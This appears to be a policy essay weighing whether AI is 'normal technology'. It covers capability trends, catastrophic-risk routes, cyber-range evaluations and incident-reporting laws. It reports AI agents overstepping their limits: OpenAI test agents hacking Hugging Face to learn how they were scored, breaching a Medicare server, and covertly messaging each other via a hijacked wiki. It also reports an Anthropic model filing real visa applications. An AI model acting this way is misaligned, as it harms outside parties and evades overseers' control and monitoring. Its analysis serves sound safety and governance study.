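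These short horizons are compatible with a real acceleration at Anthropic, because an assistant that often fails at longer tasks can still save a researcher time if the researcher notices the failures. But the data count against the idea that AI can already carry out research alone. So does an experiment METR ran earlier in 2026, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR gave six models the task of shortening the training time of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already heavily optimised. People had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each further 1% gain. With budgets of up to $10,000 a run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. AI was cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300. The experiment predates the newest models, which may do better.

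Recursive self-improvement would be self-sustaining if each improvement sped up research enough to bring the next one at least as quickly, without extra staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR's later report does not contradict this, because research can run at twice its former pace without accelerating further. However, METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months and warned of a significant risk of faster acceleration. It was not confident about the bottlenecks and had changed its mind about them several times during the investigation.

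### Forecasts

Forecasts range from about a year to several decades, partly because they concern different events. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates Anthropic's internal data to nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades is for economic and social effects.

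The same forecast can look too slow or too fast depending on the measure. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a fast takeoff within a few years. Mowshowitz considers the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. But the scenario had AI completing months-long human tasks by late 2026, and METR's latest horizon is about a week. The scenario's forecasts have since been revised.

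Forecasts on the website Metaculus have a similar problem with definitions. In 2025 its users gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that success in such exams does not even show whether AI will replace professional workers.

Capability on checkable tasks has grown fast by every measure here, doubling in less time than most legislation takes to pass. The argument that slow AI progress justifies national rules first therefore has to rest on slow diffusion through organisations. The evidence for slow diffusion is strongest for firms that must reorganise before they benefit and weakest for the AI laboratories. It does not show that catastrophic harm can happen only after wide adoption.

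## Whether catastrophic risk follows widespread use or frontier capability

Slow adoption delays a catastrophe only if the catastrophe needs many users. Premise 1 holds that AI does serious harm mainly through use, but "use" can mean a hundred million people using a chatbot or a single person using one. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and gradual social harm. They treat arms races as a cause of accidents, which leaves four routes to very large-scale damage: an accident in a deployed system, misuse by a few attackers, loss of control over a system inside the company that built it, and slow social damage from mass use.

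### How many users each route needs

An accident starts when an organisation puts an AI system in charge of something important, the system meets a situation its makers did not test, and it does the wrong thing until somebody notices and stops it. This becomes a catastrophe if many people rely on the same system, or if one operator has given it control of something many people depend on, such as a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. Slow adoption would delay that accident, since one company's agent would need years to reach nearly every device. It would protect a power grid less, because one careless operator could cause the accident, although most operators would try the system on less important work first.

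Misuse needs very few users, sometimes only one, and nobody else needs to have adopted AI. An attacker pays for, downloads or steals a capable model, uses it to plan or carry out an attack, and then has to overcome the target's defences. The number of victims depends on the target and the weapon.

A developer could lose control of a model before releasing it to any customers. Suppose the company lets the model write code or run experiments on its computers. If the model pursues a goal that its developers did not intend, and their monitoring misses this, it could copy itself or break into outside systems. Narayanan and Kapoor count an agent that "escapes" and copies itself as a case of misalignment, and they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They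 compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

Slow social damage requires the most widespread use of AI. It includes heavy job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if AI is a normal technology, such harms will matter far more than the catastrophic ones, though they doubt that the social harms threaten human survival. Premise 1 fits this route almost by definition, because the damage grows with use.

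The premise that catastrophic risk follows widespread use therefore holds for slow social damage and most accidents, but not for misuse or loss of control. How much that matters depends on what other obstacles an attacker or an uncontrolled system would face.

### Jobs and attackers

Kapoor and Narayanan addressed this gap in May 2026, in their reply to Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised their first essay and agreed that the economy looked normal. Three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were still rising, even for radiologists. He asked what would follow if the essay was wrong, citing an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that recursive self-improvement has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028.

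Thompson disagreed about risk. According to the 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argued that all general-purpose technologies bring new dangers, but that AI's dangers are emergent, so even developers do not know in advance what a model will be able to do. He worried that AI would quickly become dangerous in many fields at once, and thought this justified restricting what companies may release.

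Kapoor and Narayanan replied that slow adoption supports their forecast for jobs but not their view of misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much society spends on strengthening defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw their main evidence about that balance from software security. For years, programs such as fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these programs, yet they became mainly defensive tools. Defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing, and the security industry paid for much of the development. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should require drastic measures if society has already absorbed tools like these.

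They admit that earlier transitions were painful. For a brief period, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and consider the AI companies' programmes to help defenders important but insufficient.

The reply answers only part of Thompson's argument. A fuzzer has a known purpose, so defenders knew how to use it. It is harder to prepare for a capability that surprises its own developer. Kapoor and Narayanan can say that general resilience helps whatever the source of harm, which is plausible for software, since a hospital with good backups recovers faster from any attack. But this argument rests on the quality of defences, so it doesn't help a supporter of national rules who relies on slow adoption to limit the risk from attackers.

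### The most aggressive adopters

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, had criticised the premise on other grounds in 2025. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he argues that the average speed of adoption is the wrong measure, because the most aggressive users determine how soon AI has large effects, and a hospital choosing a sepsis tool is among the most cautious. His example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update, it called itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down briefly and restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

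Alexander also argues that AI enters institutions without their permission. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute what such figures measure. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that total included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing availability with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

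These are good replies to the claim that medicine has handed its decisions to AI, but they do not answer Alexander's other argument, which concerns only the AI laboratories, the government and the military. The laboratories are lightly regulated and face few of the other obstacles to adoption. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week, and the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. The AI Futures Project also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI. It argues that the American military depends on models from civilian companies, which may discourage the government from regulating them.

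Alexander expects AI to speed up research inside the laboratories until the technology far exceeds human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the *Guide* that self-improvement would not lead to this, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so a better technical design does not remove them. They declined to reply point by point because they thought he had mostly talked past them.

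They disagree about whether outside limits, such as restricted access to money, machines and data, would hold against a very capable system. Alexander thinks they would hold for AI near human level and fail above it. He argues that ordinary computer security protects against the equivalent of petty criminals, whereas a hostile superintelligence would be like a foreign intelligence service, against which a strong password is little use. He adds that the balance of attack and defence doesn't matter if the defender's AI is working against its owner. No evidence from existing systems can settle this. But on either view the number of paying customers is irrelevant, because the question is whether the laboratory can control what it has built.

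Alexander also rejects the distinction between speculative risks and others. Nuclear war is supposed to be a non-speculative risk, yet Metaculus forecasts of one before 2050 ranged from 16% at the first quartile to 40% at the third. In early March 2020 the danger of a global covid pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions, and governments that waited for proof acted too late. This is a fair objection to ignoring speculative risks, but a weaker one to the policy in the 2025 essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments to fund research into such risks and be ready to change course.

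### Attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has produced some of the best evidence that a capability can be dangerous before many people use it. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must complete a long series of steps to take over a system. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

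The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73% of a set of expert-level exercises in which the player has to exploit a weakness to find hidden text. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement from three successes to six may be partly luck. The results are stronger evidence that two companies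 had models able to finish the attack than that the newer version was better at it.

Both ranges were easier than real attacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system and reports that the tests begin after the attacker has gained initial access to the network. The Decoder adds that the April test had no active defenders or security monitoring. The results therefore apply best to badly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. A large bank would be a much harder target, but many of the schools and hospitals that worry Kapoor and Narayanan have weak defences.

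Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, and the American government, according to Lawfare, briefly banned access to Mythos worldwide. Yet sceptics in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is good evidence that capability alone is not enough to cause one, since an attacker also needs a motive, a target and a way in. It is weaker evidence that the danger is small, because serious attacks take time to prepare and victims may not discover a break-in for months.

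In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models, without a human attacker. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An independent investigation published by METR in August reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the main aim of the attack seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

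This attack is the clearest counterexample to the idea that harm comes much more from deployment than from development. The agents were being tested, so the spread of AI among customers played no part in the attack, and the victim was an outside company. The damage was far from catastrophic, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew.

The event also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. They predicted that systems which pursue a goal too literally would fail early and visibly, like the robot that steals paperclips. On METR's reading, something similar happened here, and the failure was visible long before AI could cause the most serious harm. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected such failures to occur while the stakes were low. Here, a third party disclosed the attack four days before the developer traced it to its own agents.

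### What an attacker needs besides AI

Biology gives more support to the view that capability alone creates little catastrophic risk. Someone with a dangerous plan still has to carry it out physically, and AI has so far helped more with the planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. AISI checked the protocols' feasibility in a laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at some hard laboratory tasks.

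A randomised trial found no such advantage when novices did a whole series of tasks themselves. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues assigned 153 people to work with AI or with the internet alone. The full series was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were about the same size, that was about four people with AI and five without.

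The trial is the best evidence available on what novices can do, because random assignment rules out the possibility that more able people chose to use AI. But with so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models had appeared by October 2026. The trial shows that AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but AI may still have made a difference.

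The two findings are compatible if the practical work is the difficult part of an attack. In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker who has the information still needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. A government can intervene at each of these points, and they suggest screening orders, controlling materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the defences.

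A critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI. It argues that AI can create this danger without being autonomous, simply by making pathogens easier to design and make, and that the best models already give meaningful help. The trial is evidence against such help for complete novices. It provides little evidence about trained biologists or states with their own laboratories, who already have the equipment and practical skill that the novices lacked. The group able to misuse AI in this way may therefore be small at first and include the most capable attackers.

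Attackers face real obstacles in biology, but these have little to do with how fast AI spreads through the economy. Dangerous materials would be just as hard to obtain if every law firm and hospital used AI, but much easier to obtain if suppliers stopped checking their customers. The evidence from biology therefore supports investment in resilience, but not the premise that people are safe while AI use remains limited.

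### Predictions about persuasion and forecasting

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think AI will be much easier to control if it is no more capable than people who work with its help, and especially if it cannot talk them into things.

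The evidence on persuasion now counts against them, because expert human performance is evidently not the upper limit. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

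Whether the study refutes the prediction depends on what counts as acting against one's self-interest. Donors give something up, so the test is more demanding than asking people whether they have changed their minds. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier experiment in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily. A donor may also be pleased with the gift afterwards. An employee who loses her job because an AI persuaded her to disable a safeguard has acted against her interest much more clearly, but researchers would struggle to test that realistically.

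*AI is not normal technology* cites further evidence that AI is persuasive. In a 2025 study, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponents was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. The study measured people's opinions and did not test whether they acted differently. The critique also cites suicides that people have linked to chatbot conversations. These cases come closer to meeting the condition about self-interest, but they don't show whether the AI was more persuasive than a trained person would have been.

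Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, though perhaps not for much longer. According to the same critique, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but remained about 20% behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in such tests. A linear extrapolation has the models matching superforecasters by mid-2027. The prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters, particularly teams with simple automated tools, so neither overtaking the median member of the public nor matching superforecasters would refute it.

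Alexander argued that there is no reason to expect AI to stop at the current human level. He noted that human forecasting improved when Philip Tetlock identified superforecasters, and again when websites began combining many people's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the *Guide* that they had never meant a fixed level, since people forecast better with better polling, more training and new tools, some of which AI may provide. They expect raw computing power to bring little further advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess.

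The LessWrong critique identifies a problem with this reply. If people can use AI, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people, so AI can never outperform them. The original prediction avoids this problem by giving the human teams only simple tools, so it could still be clearly proved wrong. For the control of AI, however, a more useful test would be whether people using the best AI forecast better than that AI alone. According to the critique, human help stopped improving the best AI's play in chess around 2013.

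### The adaptation window

A dangerous capability usually appears first in the models of one or two companies and later in models that anyone can obtain. The months in between are an adaptation window, when the developer can restrict access, watch for misuse and let defenders use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The window closes when someone releases an open-weight model with the same capability, because people can run it without supervision and its developer can't recall it.

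Estimates of the window's length vary. AISI put the lag of open-weight models at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated a few months at most, which is shorter partly because they also counted closed models that companies sell access to. Those models are less freely available than open ones, since the seller can still refuse requests or cut off a customer.

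A lag of several months can mean a large difference in ability. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so open-weight models that followed the same path 6 to 10 months later could handle tasks only about a third to a seventh as long as those the best models can handle. This conversion is rough because METR's tasks differ from an attacker's work. The lag also implies that in less than a year, anyone will be able to do what the best models can do today.

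Defenders may not get the whole window, because it opens when a capability exists and they can act only after someone notices it. If testers recognise a capability four months into a six-month window, defenders have two months left. AISI's newer results for Mythos Preview came from a later version of a model it had already tested, and AISI warns that such updates can change its estimates without a new release.

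Slow adoption then becomes a problem for defenders. A software company may repair a flaw within days, but a hospital has to find out which of its machines are affected, test the repair and install it without interrupting care. If the defence itself requires AI, it will also be slowed by the budgets, approvals and staff training that slow other uses of AI. Attackers have none of these obligations. The evidence that organisations take years to absorb new technology therefore also suggests that many will not finish within a window of months. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the need for speed in their 2025 essay, which recommends incentives for defenders to adopt AI.

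Governments can try to gain more time to prepare by asking developers to submit models for testing before release. But a country's restrictions on its own developers extend that time only until a developer elsewhere releases a similar model. Countries without frontier developers depend even more on foreign decisions. How long their hospitals have to prepare depends on when companies abroad release their models and whether anyone tells the hospitals in advance what those models can do.

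## Learning from incidents

According to premises 2 and 3, harm from AI will show first in small, visible cases, and institutions will turn those cases into rules in time. This can work only if the harm is survivable, so that somebody remains to correct the mistake. People must also notice the harm, trace it to its cause and report it to someone who can act. Similar cases must happen often enough to show a pattern, and a regulator must then make a rule and enforce it.

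### Aircraft, share prices and social media

Aviation meets these conditions better than almost any other industry. Flight recorders and wreckage let investigators reconstruct a crash, and under international rules they do so to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The industry also learns from near misses. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for reporting near misses, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake are usually not punished for it.

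Even aviation regulators sometimes learn too late from one crash to prevent the next. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, American regulators ordered new instructions for pilots but let the model keep flying. Less than five months later, another crashed in Ethiopia after the same flight-control software activated when it should not have.

The Flash Crash of 2010 also met most of the conditions. American share prices plunged on 6 May and largely recovered within about half an hour, so the crash was widely noticed but the market survived. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved circuit breakers that halt trading in a single share when its price moves too far. It did so before regulators published their account of the causes in late September, and years before American prosecutors charged a British trader in 2015 with contributing to the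 crash. The SEC could act quickly because it already supervised the exchanges and because a trading halt helps regardless of what caused the plunge.

Attempts to establish which harms social media causes have failed, so regulators have had no agreed finding to turn into a rule. A teenager who becomes depressed may have spent hours a day on an app, but she may also have slept badly or had trouble at school, and nobody else saw quite the same feed. The companies hold much of the data that could help separate these causes.

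Some AI failures are easy to notice. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers evidently had not expected anyone to exchange more than a few messages with it. Users noticed the problem within days, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. But an AI agent that enters a computer system without permission may leave traces only in logs that nobody reads.

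### Reporting duties and their thresholds

Governments can require developers to report failures that outsiders would miss. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with such a requirement for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). American states have begun to adopt similar ones.

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants, to report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) lists these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* gives August 2026 as the starting date. However,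 in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect yet.

The other duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act requires only that their developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed a voluntary code of practice that adds fixed deadlines, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

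California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes what they must report, including harm from a catastrophic risk, a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, and a loss of control that results in death or injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

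New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, according to *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that quotes the statute. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders may learn little from them. Illinois has a similar framework, SB 315, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traces to California's example.

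| Reporting duty | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 after disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
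| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These thresholds exclude many of the small failures that regulators are supposed to learn from. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California officials, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance on high-risk systems that the AI Act does not require anyone to report an incident that is not "serious".

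OpenAI told European authorities about the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. According to TNW, one gap is that the duty to report begins only once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that it had never released. Laboratories often test their most capable models for months before release, so the gap covers a period when new dangers are likely to appear.

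Another incident caused no measurable damage. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the EU's AI Office. OpenAI confirmed the incident in September and filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived. Because nobody had stolen anything, it is unclear whether any of the code's deadlines applied.

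*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a permanent investigation agency and a way for members of the public to report incidents. These proposals would bring AI closer to aviation, where investigators do not have to rely on the manufacturer's account.

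### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it got the Medicare server to run its commands without a password. It read some internal files and settings, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

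Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff read the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, 92 days after it happened.

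A legal deadline would have removed only part of this delay. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach, Australia would have learned of it at least 26 days earlier. The 54 days before the breach was recorded would have remained, because OpenAI had not yet noticed it. A deadline that applied only to incidents involving death or injury would not have covered this breach.

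OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had missed the breach and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why.

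OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs, a search it had begun after the attack on Hugging Face. This is some evidence for premise 2, since one visible failure led the company to find others while the harm was still minor. But OpenAI itself chose to search and held the records. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such cases was currently up to them.

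Australian officials also depended on OpenAI after they learned of the breach. Australia's signals intelligence agency had to arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco. A ministerial staff member worried that OpenAI might publish the incident before the government was ready, and the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask the company to say nothing unless both sides agreed. Australian inspectors also could not search OpenAI's servers in California.

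India is in a similar position. *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* (Shinde, 2026) quotes an executive who calls the country "overwhelmingly a deployer of others’ models" and wants its AI safety institute to be able to reproduce failures like the Hugging Face attack using the models that Indian banks and ministries buy. India could then find some dangers without waiting for a developer to report them, though only in models that the developer lets it test.

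### What a clean record can show

Researchers looking for patterns often use databases of news stories about AI. The best known, the AI Incident Database, holds more than 2,000 reports of tangible harm from systems already in use, but it leaves out near misses. It also has the selection bias of journalism, because reporters write about cases that are striking and easy to explain, and about companies that readers know.

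An incident database built from news reports can mislead. Suppose that in one year chatbots give harmful advice in 100 cases, while faulty software wrongly stops 1,000 people's welfare payments. If journalists report half of the chatbot cases and 1% of the welfare cases, the database will contain 50 chatbot cases and 10 welfare cases. Someone who counts entries will conclude that chatbots are the bigger problem, although the welfare errors were ten times as common. The count also cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often people used each system without trouble.

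Companies that search their own logs can find cases that journalists would miss, but the number they find depends on how hard they look. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data. The rise in known incidents in late 2026 therefore partly reflects a larger search.

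The most important number for premise 2 is the rate of catastrophes, and so far the count is zero. A short calculation gives the most that this record can show. Suppose that every release of a frontier model has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that the releases are independent. The probability that *n* releases all pass without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

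(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when *p* is small the solution is roughly *p* = 3/*n*. After 30 releases without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand would take 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. The bound is an upper limit, so the true risk may be far lower, but the clean record alone is not enough to establish that.

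The calculation also requires comparable trials, but developers release new models because they differ from the old ones. If a model is the first that can take over a company network, the safe release of 30 weaker models is poor evidence about it. With a single comparable release, the exact upper bound is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Counting a billion conversations with the same model as separate trials would not solve this, because they would all share any flaw in that model.

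Missed incidents weaken the bound further. If people notice only a quarter of the incidents of some kind, a record with none gives an upper bound of about 12/*n* instead of 3/*n*. A catastrophe that nobody survived would leave no record.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so investigators can spot a pattern in them much sooner. An airline, for example, can learn that pilots are misreading an approach before any of them crashes. However, to estimate the risk of an accident from near misses, an investigator has to know how often near misses become accidents, and nobody yet knows this for AI agents.

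### Months and doublings

Learning from an incident takes as long as detecting it, making rules and bringing companies into compliance. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems are a slow case. The Commission proposed them in April 2021, the AI Act entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024, and most of the duties are now due to apply in December 2027, 80 months after the proposal.

SB 53 is an example of fast lawmaking. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, about 12 months after its introduction. But California had already had a long public debate about a broader bill by Wiener, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The process took almost two years if counted from the introduction of that earlier bill.

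Neither figure includes the time taken to detect the incident. In the Medicare case, almost three months passed between the breach and the email. Adding that delay would bring the fast case to 15 months and the slow case to 83. In 15 months, the time horizon of the best models would grow about eighteenfold at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or a little more than fourfold at the older doubling time of seven months.

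Even at the older pace, the slow case would cover almost 12 doublings, and the record so far is a more reliable comparison than extrapolating that far. Between March 2023 and November 2026, while the EU was still passing and postponing its rules, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is a 600-fold increase in 44 months.

The eighteenfold difference in time horizon shows only that the models a rule eventually governs may be very different from the one that prompted it. Risk won't necessarily grow in proportion, because an attacker needs more than a capable model. It could rise much more slowly than capability, or jump when a model passes some threshold.

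A law that lists dangerous capabilities or product types may be out of date by the time it takes effect, whereas a duty to report unauthorised access to other people's computers would still make sense for a much stronger model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting may leave society exposed. A law like SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence lawmakers will need for later rules.

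Even after a reporting law passes, its key terms can remain unsettled for years. The United States enacted a reporting law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in 2022. Four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The SEC was able to act only five weeks after the Flash Crash because it already had the power to do so. Premise 3 is therefore much more plausible where an agency with suitable powers exists before the incident than where a legislature has to create one afterwards.

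### What followed the incidents of 2026

Companies changed their practices within weeks. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had strengthened the containment of its models, expanded its monitoring and slowed some training. Four days later it asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes this as a surprising reversal. Diario TI is more cautious, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom asked for harmonised rules without mentioning SB 53.

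At the Australian hearing in October, Kwon apologised and said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately. The company was also reviewing its agents' tests dating back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). These changes are voluntary, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

Anthropic's disclosures that month showed that detection was still slow. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, in May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and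 told the police in early October.

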